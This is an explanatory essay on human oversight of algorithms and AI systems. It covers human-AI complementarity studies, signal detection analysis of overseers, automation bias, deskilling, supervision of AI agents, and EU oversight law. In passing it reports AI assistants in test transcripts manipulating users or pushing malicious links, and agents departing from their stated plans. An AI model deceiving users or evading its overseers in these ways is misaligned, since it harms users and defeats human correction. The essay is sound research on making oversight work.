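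The most favourable field evidence for pairing comes from sales forecasting. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies where planners could adjust a computer's forecast of demand. In three of the four, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to help the most, while small ones often made forecasts worse. Lowering a forecast was also much more likely to improve it than raising it.

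One would expect this if large adjustments usually had a specific reason, such as a customer cancelling an order, and small ones came from tinkering. Upward adjustments went in the wrong direction more often than downward ones, which suggests optimism. A company could keep most of the benefit by requiring a written reason for each adjustment and rejecting any that are small.

In hiring, the results were worse. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Workers hired with the test stayed about 15% longer. Managers could still choose a lower-scoring applicant over a higher-scoring one, and those who appeared to do this more often hired workers who left sooner. If the managers had mainly been acting on good private information, their exceptions should have improved the results. However, the study compared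 managers who did not make exceptions at random, so some of the difference may reflect other ways in which those managers or their workplaces were worse.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined bail judges who could override an algorithm. The data come from one American city and begin in October 2016, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

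The good judges' performance is evidence that useful private information exists in bail cases. To let only those judges override the algorithm, a court would first have to identify them, using outcomes it observes only for defendants who were released. It would also need to check that they kept doing well on later cases, since a few judges in any large group will do well by luck.

The three fields fit the claim that the task determines how well experts judge. A sales planner learns within weeks whether an adjustment was right, and often hears news that isn't in the computer's data. Hiring managers and judges get no such feedback on the people they reject or detain. But the fields also differ in the quality of their algorithms and in the motives of the people overriding them, so three studies can't show that feedback explains the different results.

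### What the experiments show on average

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. The researchers expressed each result in standard deviations so that they could compare tasks that were scored differently.

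The combinations did better than people alone by 0.64 but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23. Most of the systems therefore helped the people who used them but did not achieve complementarity. In more than 95% of cases, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer, so these results mainly describe AI advice and provide little evidence about averaging the two answers or routing each case to one or the other.

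The results depended strongly on who was better alone. The table gives the difference between the combination and the better of the two.

| Experiments | Difference |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| People better than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |
| Choosing between given options | −0.27 |
| Creating text, images or other content | +0.19 |

The figure for creative tasks is based on 34 results and could be zero, but it differs significantly from the figure for decisions. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work often contains routine parts that an AI can do while a person supplies the idea. In most of the decision experiments, though, the person and the AI each did the whole task and then had to settle on one answer.

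One study in the collection used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%. If their mistakes had been independent, someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right 88% of the time on the reviews and 95% on the birds. People using the AI came within 5 percentage points of that limit on the birds but fell 19 points short on the reviews.

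The averaging arithmetic treats the two partners alike, so it can't explain why combinations did well only when people were the stronger partner. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has no basis for deciding whether the AI is wrong. If they are right, advice works best for experts who already do the task well without it.

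Comparing a combination with the better of people alone and the AI alone slightly understates how well the combination does. Suppose people and the AI both have a true accuracy of 75%, and each experiment measures them with a typical error of three percentage points. The higher of the two measurements will average nearly 77%, so a combination with a true accuracy of 75% would appear almost two points worse. This can explain a small loss when people and the AI are about equally accurate, but not the large loss when the AI is clearly better.

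The collection also leaves out tasks that neither a person nor an AI can do alone, and most of its AI systems were not generative. The same researchers have since repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find, read and analyse the studies, almost none of which were in the earlier collection. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, combinations beat people alone by 0.53. Only 171 of those results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and in these the combinations scored 0.35 below whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

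In the newer studies, combinations did better when people and the AI handled different parts of the task. Only three experiments in the earlier collection had divided the work this way, too few to draw a conclusion. Explanations from the AI were associated with larger improvements over people alone, whereas in the 2024 analysis they had made no significant difference. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these patterns as hypotheses, because studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

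The similar overall result is good evidence that better AI alone hasn't solved the problem. But this is not an independent replication, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process. Published experiments may also differ from workplaces, where people can learn over months which kinds of answers to trust.

### Routing

Routing avoids asking the expert to weigh the algorithm's answer at all. It changes the overall accuracy by:

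share of cases sent to people × (people's accuracy on those cases − the algorithm's accuracy on them)

If an algorithm decides 90% of a hospital's cases and doctors decide the rest, the doctors' accuracy matters only on their 10%. If they get 55% of those cases right and the algorithm would have got 40% right, overall accuracy is 1.5 percentage points higher than with the algorithm alone. Doctors who are less accurate than the algorithm on average can therefore still be worth employing for the cases it is most likely to get wrong.

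The radiologists met that condition because they were more accurate than the algorithm when its prediction was uncertain, and less accurate when it predicted with high confidence that a medical condition was absent. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to divide cases of airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lungs) when each reading by a radiologist costs about $10. Each case could go to the algorithm, an unaided radiologist or a radiologist who saw the algorithm's prediction.

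If missing a case costs less than about $100, the algorithm should decide almost every case. If a miss is extremely costly, radiologists should read about half the cases, mostly without seeing the algorithm's prediction. Compared with sending every patient to an unaided radiologist, the most accurate division of cases reduced the harm from wrong decisions and saved $4.90 per patient. If the radiologists had combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would have gone to a radiologist who could see the prediction. The calculation assumes that radiologists would judge the uncertain cases just as well if they saw only those cases, which may not be true if they know every case is hard.

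Routing helped much less when online workers were paired with a language model. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected 1,886 questions from nine existing tests. The questions covered factual knowledge, reasoning, long documents, and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, and the researchers took its most frequent answer. Three to five people from a pool of 420 also answered each question. Both the model and the people stated how confident they were.

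The researchers dropped one test because the model got 98% of it right, which left little room for improvement. They used 40% of the remaining 1,586 questions to set the routing rules, such as using the model's answer when its confidence is above a certain level and the people's answer otherwise. On the other 952 questions, the people's majority answer was right 49.9% of the time, the model's answer 68.9% and the best routing rule's answer 69.3%.

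A gain of 0.4 percentage points is about four questions. The researchers estimated that the study had only a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect that small, so the result is consistent with no gain. The people were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of questions, so even a perfect rule for choosing between their answers would have reached only about 78% accuracy.

The rules fell far short of that limit because the model's confidence was a poor guide to which questions people could answer correctly. On the 122 test questions where the model was least confident, it was right 37.7% of the time and people were right 35.2% of the time, so sending all of those questions to people would have slightly lowered the overall score. On the deception transcripts, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

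These results come from lay people and one fairly small model. The radiologists had years of practice, and some also had the patient's history, whereas the online workers had the same text as the model and whatever they could find on the internet. Experts might have correctly answered more of the questions the model got wrong, especially the graduate-level science ones. But a stronger model would probably get fewer questions wrong, leaving fewer errors for anyone to correct.

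Xu and colleagues also tested two kinds of help on the questions where the model was least confident. In the first, people saw the model's two most likely answers with short explanations. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. Most of the gain came from questions the model had got right. When the model was wrong, people still adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time, a sign of automation bias.

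In the second, the model split each question into about nine smaller ones, answered those on which its confidence was high, passed the rest to people and assembled a final answer. The table shows how many of the 122 questions each method got right. For people alone, it counts the majority answer.

| Type of question | Questions | People alone | Model alone | After splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
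| Looking up facts (FACTS Search) | 20 | 9 | 6 | 11 |
| Long stories (QuALITY) | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Specialist questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 11 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench) | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 12 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Deception (three tests) | 17 | 9 | 14 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 43 | 46 | 36 |

Splitting questions into parts beat both people and the model only on factual and specialist questions, by two questions each. On the long stories it beat people but only matched the model, which had answered almost all the parts itself. The factual questions suited the method because they often required several facts, as in the question of who won the presidential election in the year a certain politician was born. People could look up each fact without keeping track of the whole question.

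The science questions required considering several constraints together, and splitting the questions led to wrong answers on five of the six that people had got right. Splitting failed on the deception questions because the smaller questions could leave out the deception. In one transcript, an AI tutor giving gardening advice tried to get the user to click on a malicious link. The model split the task into ten questions about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

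Pairing may nevertheless help most with detecting deception. In Hidden Agenda, the test that included the gardening tutor, people alone did slightly better than the model across all 60 transcripts (83.3% against 81.7%), and the two made different mistakes. People noticed when an assistant was manipulating someone into giving away information such as an email address, while the model noticed technical threats such as suspicious links. Xu and colleagues suggest sending each kind of threat to whichever is better at spotting it. They found this pattern by reading the few disagreements afterwards, so the rule needs testing on new transcripts.

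## Can a person who supervises an automated system catch its mistakes?

An expert who takes advice from an algorithm still makes the decision, whereas an overseer lets the system decide and steps in only when it seems to have gone wrong. Most of the system's decisions are correct, so the overseer has to spot rare mistakes. Kahneman and Klein want people to monitor algorithms, but they also cite evidence that people become more passive and less vigilant once an algorithm is in charge.

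An overseer can do harm as well as good, because she may override correct outputs. Whether she improves the results depends on how often the system is wrong and how well she spots its errors.

### When checking makes results worse

Suppose an overseer catches 70% of a system's errors and wrongly overrides 10% of its correct outputs. Each case has only two possible answers, so every override reverses the result. The table shows what happens over 1,000 cases with two systems.

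| | System wrong in 2% of cases | System wrong in 30% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 20 | 300 |
| Errors she fixes | 14 | 210 |
| Errors she creates | 98 | 70 |
| Accuracy without her | 98% | 70% |
| Accuracy with her | 89.6% | 84% |

The supervisor makes the bad system much better and the good one much worse, although she is equally skilled in both jobs. The good system makes few errors for her to fix, and she can wrongly change any of its 980 correct outputs.

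If *p* is the system's error rate, *h* the share of errors she catches and *f* the share of correct outputs she overrides, then:

change in accuracy = p·h − (1 − p)·f

This is zero when p = f/(h + f), which here is 0.10/0.80, or 12.5%. If the system is wrong less often than that, more answers will be right without her.

The calculation treats all errors as equally bad. With the better system, she creates seven errors for each one she fixes, so her work is still worthwhile if the errors she fixes do more than seven times as much harm as those she creates. Missing a cancer may well be more than seven times as bad as recalling a healthy patient for another scan. A mistaken override also does less damage if it sends the case to someone else for a second look, because it then wastes time but doesn't change the answer.

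### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory describes how people distinguish a signal from background noise, as when a radar operator tells an aircraft from interference. For an overseer, the signal is an error by the system. Catching one is a *hit*, letting one through is a *miss*, and overriding a correct output is a *false alarm*.

On this account, each output gives the overseer some amount of evidence that it is wrong. Wrong outputs usually give more evidence than correct ones, but the two overlap, and she overrides when the evidence passes a threshold. Her *sensitivity* is how well the evidence separates wrong outputs from correct ones. If the evidence follows a normal distribution with the same spread for both kinds of output, her sensitivity, *d′*, is:

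d′ = z(h) − z(f)

Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations from the mean. For the overseer in the example, the formula gives 0.52 − (−1.28), or about 1.8. She can change her threshold without changing her sensitivity, and the table shows the effect.

| Threshold | Errors caught | Correct outputs overridden | Accuracy, system wrong in 2% | Accuracy, system wrong in 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
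| Low | 70% | 10% | 89.6% | 84.0% |
| Medium | 40% | 2% | 96.8% | 80.6% |
| High | 10% | 0.1% | 98.1% | 72.9% |

With the better system, she gets the best results by overriding almost nothing. She then catches two of the 20 errors and creates one new one. No threshold makes her a useful check on this system. To catch 70% of its errors without reducing its accuracy, she would have to override no more than 1.4% of its correct outputs, which would require a sensitivity of about 2.7.

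Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using signal detection theory to study overseers. They argue that features of the task, the system and the person can all affect an overseer's sensitivity to errors and tendency to report them. This distinction helps in assessing remedies. Telling overseers to be more suspicious lowers their threshold for reporting errors, so they catch more errors but also spoil more correct outputs. Showing them better evidence can raise their sensitivity.

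Langer and colleagues apply the theory to unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones, which requires choosing a standard of fairness. If one overseer thinks a lender should treat applicants with equal incomes alike, and another thinks it should treat applicants with equal risk alike, they will count different loan refusals as errors. No one can calculate either overseer's hit rate until someone decides which standard applies.

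### Rare errors are easier to miss

An overseer may miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer, although the worked example assumes that the share stays the same. Research on visual search has found this pattern, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory study in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did.

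For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal screening work of an American hospital. They spread these over nine months, so that only about 1% of the mammograms the radiologists read showed cancer. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in a single session, half of which showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers.

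The radiologists could see most of the cancers they had missed. Of the 15 missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six readers in the later session, and each of the other eight was found by at least one. The later session differed from the clinic in more than the number of cancers, because it was obviously an experiment. But radiologists would probably take more care over patients they believed were real, so a lack of motivation is unlikely to explain the misses in the clinic.

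Evans and colleagues think that people mainly raise their threshold when targets are rare, so they are less willing to call a doubtful shadow a cancer. False alarms were lower in the clinic (20% against 27%), which fits this explanation, though the difference could be due to chance. If the radiologists' ability to tell cancers from healthy tissue had stayed the same, raising their threshold enough to cut false alarms from 27% to 20% would have increased misses from 12% to only about 17%. The rest of the increase in misses may have come from less thorough searching, or from chance, because the sample had only 50 cancers.

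A higher threshold is often sensible. Someone who rarely sees cancer should need more evidence before reporting it, just as someone overseeing the better system should rarely override it. A higher threshold becomes a problem when a miss is much worse than a false alarm, as in cancer screening.

Adding more people doesn't necessarily help. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous white blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of them on average, and majority votes among seven students appeared to miss even more. A majority vote corrects individual errors only if most voters are right, and here the rarity of cancerous cells made all the students more likely to miss them.

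Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment on a platform where people label medical images. The platform mixed in practice images with known answers and told people whether they were right. People missed fewer cancerous cells when half the practice images showed them than when a fifth did. In every condition, 20% of the images awaiting labels showed cancerous cells, so what people had recently seen must have changed how they judged.

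The low-prevalence effect, in which people miss more targets when targets are rare, is hard to remove. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several remedies that failed in earlier research, including making people wait before answering and showing them which parts of an image they hadn't looked at. But *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* did not find the effect, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy.

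These studies tested people who searched images themselves, so the results may not apply to people checking a machine's answers. If they do, someone overseeing a more accurate system will have fewer errors to find but will be more likely to miss each one.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of an alert, without adequate checking. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment on it that used a simulated flight task. Some participants had only the instruments, while others also had a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. Participants with the computer were worse at monitoring than those without it. They missed events when the computer failed to alert them (errors of omission) and followed wrong recommendations that contradicted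 instruments they knew to be accurate (errors of commission).

Recent experiments with professionals have found similar problems. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 48 doctors and final-year medical students classified recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI system's help. The researchers told them the system had been 96% accurate in tests, but reduced its actual accuracy over four blocks of ten recordings each, from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then zero.

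The participants' own accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the system had got worse, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked about changes. In the last block, the picture and sound of each heartbeat came from different recordings, which should have been a further warning.

These figures also give a rough idea of hits and false alarms. Every output in the last block was wrong, so the participants caught only 58% of the errors there. In the first block, nine outputs in ten were right but the participants were right only 81% of the time, so they would have done better to accept every output. They must have overridden between 10% and 21% of the correct outputs, depending on how often they caught the wrong one.

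Half the participants had to classify each recording themselves before seeing the system's answer. Their unaided accuracy stayed steady, so they could have protected themselves by sticking to their first answers. But forming their own opinion first didn't help overall, and in the last block they got 52% correct, against 65% for those who saw the system's answer first. They lost confidence in their own judgement sooner than they lost trust in the system. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the system's claimed 96% accuracy led participants to doubt themselves when they disagreed with it.

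More than a third of the participants were students, and the system failed faster and more completely than most real ones would. A gradual decline might be even harder to notice. But a doctor on a ward could examine the patient and look at other tests, which might make some errors easier to catch.

People may also accept a wrong answer simply because it is already in front of them, whoever produced it. To separate this effect from trust in machines, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a mark of 5 out of 10 for a student's exercise. Each exercise had five answers, already marked right or wrong, so the teachers could easily work out that the fair mark was 8 in one version and 2 in the other. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the 5, and others that an AI system had.

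When the fair mark was 8, teachers' final marks were off by an average of 1.4 points if they thought the 5 came from a colleague and 1.6 points if they thought it came from the AI system. A regression estimated the difference at 0.3. When the fair mark was 2, the supposed source made no significant difference. Teachers left much of a three-point error in place even when they thought a colleague had made it, and the AI label made this slightly worse when the 5 was too low. Each teacher reviewed only one exercise, in return for a 50-cent donation to charity, so some may not have tried very hard.

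In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had planted errors in about a quarter of the ratings. The experts disagreed with 44% of the wrong ratings and 10% of the correct ones. They caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. If the same rates applied to yes-or-no decisions, these experts would improve a system's results only if it was wrong more than about 19% of the time. Errors would probably be much rarer in ordinary use, and the prevalence studies suggest that the experts would then catch a smaller share of them.

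According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people rely more on automation as it becomes more reliable, but still less than its reliability justifies. The radiologists who gave an algorithm too little weight, and the participants who overrode correct outputs in Schlicker's first block, fit this pattern. People who rely on a system too little on average can still follow it when it is wrong, because they can't tell which of its outputs are mistakes.

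### What an overseer needs to see and know

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, connect signal detection with Brunswik's lens model. Cues that an output is wrong might include a low confidence score or a conflict with another source. For monitoring to work, the overseer has to receive the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. She also needs the authority and the means to act on what she finds.

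Some errors can't be detected from any single output. If a lender's algorithm refuses slightly too many applicants from one district, each refusal may look reasonable by itself. Someone who checks one application at a time can't see the pattern, however alert she is.

Time limits how much an overseer can notice. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan et al., 2025), people with a background in computer science or psychology had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for 82 student answers. That left less than 15 seconds to read each answer, compare it with the model solution and check the mark. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about other approaches, such as learning where the system was weak or concentrating on borderline marks. The study recorded how participants worked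 and felt, so it doesn't show which approach catches the most errors.

Some overseers try to avoid depending on the system by doing the whole task again. Suppose an overseer answers each yes-or-no case herself and overrides the system whenever they disagree. If she is right in 85% of cases, the final accuracy will also be 85%, because her answer is always the final one. She therefore improves accuracy only if she is more accurate than the system. But organisations often introduce a system because it is more accurate than their staff, and *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) points out the irony of then appointing the same people to correct it.

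A person who is less accurate than an automated system can still be a useful overseer if she has information the system lacks, or if checking an answer is easier than finding one. Few people can work out the prime factors of 8,633 in their heads, but most can check a proposed answer by multiplying 89 by 97. There is rarely such a simple way to check a diagnosis or a risk score. How well a person can oversee decisions therefore depends partly on the task, just as how well an expert can make them does.

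*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes a more successful example. Workers at an American child-welfare hotline used an algorithm's risk scores to help decide which reports of possible maltreatment to investigate. A technical fault made some of the displayed scores wrong. The workers were less likely to follow the algorithm's recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

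These workers had two advantages that many overseers lack. They saw the details of the report as well as the score, so they could notice when the two didn't fit. They also decided every case themselves, which may have kept them more attentive than someone who only watches for failures. But a "wrong" score here is one that differed from what the algorithm should have shown. The study is good evidence that experienced workers can resist faulty scores, but weaker evidence that they would notice when a correctly calculated score was misleading about a family.

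Overseeing a system also gives people few chances to learn. Someone who checks 50 outputs a day from a system that is wrong in 0.1% of cases will see an incorrect output about once every 20 working days. If she doesn't notice the error, she may never find out about it. Kahneman and Klein's condition of prolonged practice with rapid, clear feedback is therefore hard to meet, even in a field where people who do the work themselves get plenty of feedback.

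### Does automation wear away the skill needed to check it?

An overseer may start with the right skills but lose them through lack of practice. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this argument about industrial plants and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Automation takes over the routine work through which operators practise their skills, but leaves them to deal with the failures, which are often harder. As the system improves, its operators get less practice and are less prepared to take over. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the same thing is happening with current AI systems.

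Automation can affect an operator's awareness as well as her skill. A pilot who has been flying by hand already knows the aircraft's speed, height and recent behaviour when something goes wrong. One who has been watching an autopilot may have to work these out before responding, even if she is just as good at flying.

The best-known recent evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Some AI systems highlight possible growths on the screen during the examination. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations that experienced doctors at four Polish centres carried out without AI before and after the centres introduced such a system. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these examinations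 before the system arrived and in 22.4% afterwards.

This fits Bainbridge's argument, but the study didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI or not, so other changes could explain the fall. The centres carried out nearly twice as many colonoscopies in the later period, and busier doctors may have searched less carefully. The patients may also have differed in ways the researchers couldn't fully adjust for. A stronger test would introduce AI at randomly chosen centres, then compare examinations done without AI at those centres and at the others.

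If AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have become used to a system that drew their attention to growths and searched less actively when it was switched off, without losing any skill. In that case they might recover after a few days without it, whereas a loss of skill could take much longer to repair. The result matters for oversight either way, because a doctor who searches less actively is less likely to notice a growth the system has missed.

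Using AI doesn't have to reduce skill. Faas and colleagues cite research in which explanations from an AI system helped people learn. Someone who has to find out why a system disagrees with her may get better feedback than she would working alone. But *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* warns that people may accept a fluent answer, especially from a language model, instead of looking for information themselves. People who do this miss the practice they would get from searching.

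New workers may be more at risk than experienced ones. The doctors in the colonoscopy study had learned to find growths before they had the AI system. Mitchell and colleagues worry that people who use AI from the start may never acquire the skills they would need to supervise it. Studies of experienced professionals can't show whether this will happen.

### Supervising agents that take many steps

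An AI agent carries out a task in steps, such as reading files, writing code and running programs, and may ask a person for permission along the way. Its user has to pursue her own goal while checking what the agent does. According to Mitchell and colleagues, people who are repeatedly asked for approval can develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Signal detection theory helps explain why. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps, each with an independent 1% chance of a serious mistake. The agent has about a 40% chance of making at least one. The table compares the low and high thresholds from the earlier example.

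| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes caught | 70% | 10% |
| Needless interruptions per task | About 5 | About 1 in every 20 tasks |
| Chance that at least one mistake gets through | 14% | 36% |

A user with the low threshold prevents most of the mistakes but stops the agent needlessly about five times in every task. Each stop may take only a minute, since she can look more closely and then let the agent continue. But if she supervises ten tasks a day, she will stop it needlessly about 50 times. She may understandably raise her threshold, and her approval then makes little difference to safety.

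In practice, an agent's steps depend on each other. A mistaken assumption in its plan can affect every later step, and each of those steps may look sensible to a user who has forgotten the assumption. She therefore needs to remember the goal, the plan and the earlier steps while the agent produces new material faster than she can read it.

Mitchell and colleagues describe research by Dhanorkar and colleagues on experienced software developers who supervised coding agents. The developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Both shortcuts save time and often work, but an agent can depart from its plan, and tests catch only the kinds of failure somebody thought to test for. The developers also became so detached from the code that they struggled to find and fix even simple problems.

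Fractionated expertise adds to the problem. Mitchell and colleagues note that experts rely on AI too much when they work slightly outside their specialism. They give the example of an experienced developer who uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language. She may not recognise a mistake that a specialist in that language would see at once.

Mitchell and colleagues argue a position, and much of their evidence on agents is users' accounts of their own experience. Their paper gives good reason to doubt that a person who clicks "approve" has checked anything, but it reports no hit rate or false-alarm rate for people who supervise agents. Without those rates, nobody can use it to calculate how reliable an agent must be before human approval stops helping. Researchers could measure both rates by planting mistakes in some of an agent's steps, as the *EduPanel* researchers did with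 ratings, though they would have to plant very few for the results to apply to ordinary work.

Poor supervision may also affect later systems. Developers often train language models on people's reactions to the models' outputs. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which this training reinforces the effects of weak oversight. If tired users approve faulty steps and developers treat those approvals as signs of good work, the next model will learn to repeat the faults.

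## How should oversight be arranged for different kinds of task?

Employers, hospitals and courts have to arrange human oversight before researchers find out how reliable overseers are. European law already gives people a right to human review of some automated decisions, and it will soon require human oversight of many more systems.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, lending, policing and medicine. The company that provides such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is running. Under the text as amended in July 2026, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must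 also be able "to remain aware" of automation bias.

Knowing about a bias doesn't make anyone immune to it, and a warning may make an overseer object more readily without making her better at spotting errors. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, doesn't deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. Context matters because the hospital or bank using a system usually decides how many cases an overseer must check per hour. Faas and colleagues summarise four conditions for effective oversight from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over one's own conduct (not being exhausted, for example) and the motivation to do the job properly. Article 14 of the Act covers power and knowledge in some detail but contains little about tiredness or motivation.

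It is much harder to test whether an overseer will notice when to press a stop button than to test whether the button works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) gives effective human oversight as a key example of a requirement that traditional compliance tests can't easily handle. Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, but it requires oversight to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. A regulator could therefore reasonably ask for evidence of how well overseers detect errors and accept different arrangements for different tasks.

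The strictest rule covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. If each checker would wrongly confirm 20% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 4%. But two people looking at the same pair of similar faces will often make the same mistake, so the figure could be much closer to 20%. Requiring both to agree also loses more true matches. If each checker independently rejects 10% of them, 19% will be lost. Gaube and colleagues worked through an example from hiring and found a risk that it would be unclear which of the two designated overseers was responsible for what.

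Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed fields, such as employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

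Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, reproduced in GDPR.eu's *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When the exception is a contract or consent, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention.

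Whether the rule on automated decisions applies depends largely on the word "solely". The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* describes processing as automated where it happens without human intervention. Read literally, this might allow a bank to avoid the rule by employing a clerk to approve every decision without checking it. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, when it held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it. The British equivalent, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions*, counts a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in it. How often the clerk overrides the system can't establish whether the involvement is meaningful, because a clerk who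 checks carefully and agrees leaves the same record as one who doesn't look.

The European Commission has proposed relaxing Article 22. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the proposal would turn Article 22 from a right into a provision setting out when automated decisions are allowed. Another law firm, Taylor Wessing (2025), says automation could count as necessary for a contract even where a person could have made the decision. The digital-rights group EDRi found in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early draft from the member states appeared to drop the change. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026 (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), but the European Parliament had yet to agree its own, so the existing Article 22 still applies.

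### Can people do what the rules assume?

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that rules like these rest on the unexamined assumption that people can notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes. He concludes from the research that people can't do this reliably. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies that all depend on this ability. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some emphasise that officials may depart from the algorithm, and some require human input to be meaningful.

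Green thinks policies that require human oversight of algorithms may do harm as well as failing to help. An agency can adopt a faulty algorithm, reassure the public that an official has the final say, and blame the official when something goes wrong. Green would rely on institutional oversight instead. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all for that decision and produce evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. It could then go ahead only after public review and democratic approval.

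The studies of automation bias and rare errors support Green, but his conclusion is probably too broad. The child-welfare workers resisted faulty risk scores, so people can sometimes catch an algorithm's mistakes. It seems more reasonable to require each agency to show that its own overseers can do this. An agency could measure how many errors its overseers catch and how many correct outputs they wrongly change, because below a certain system error rate their changes do more harm than good. Green's case for democratic approval is harder to assess. He bases it mainly on the failings of current policies, and public approval doesn't ensure that anyone has studied the error rates.

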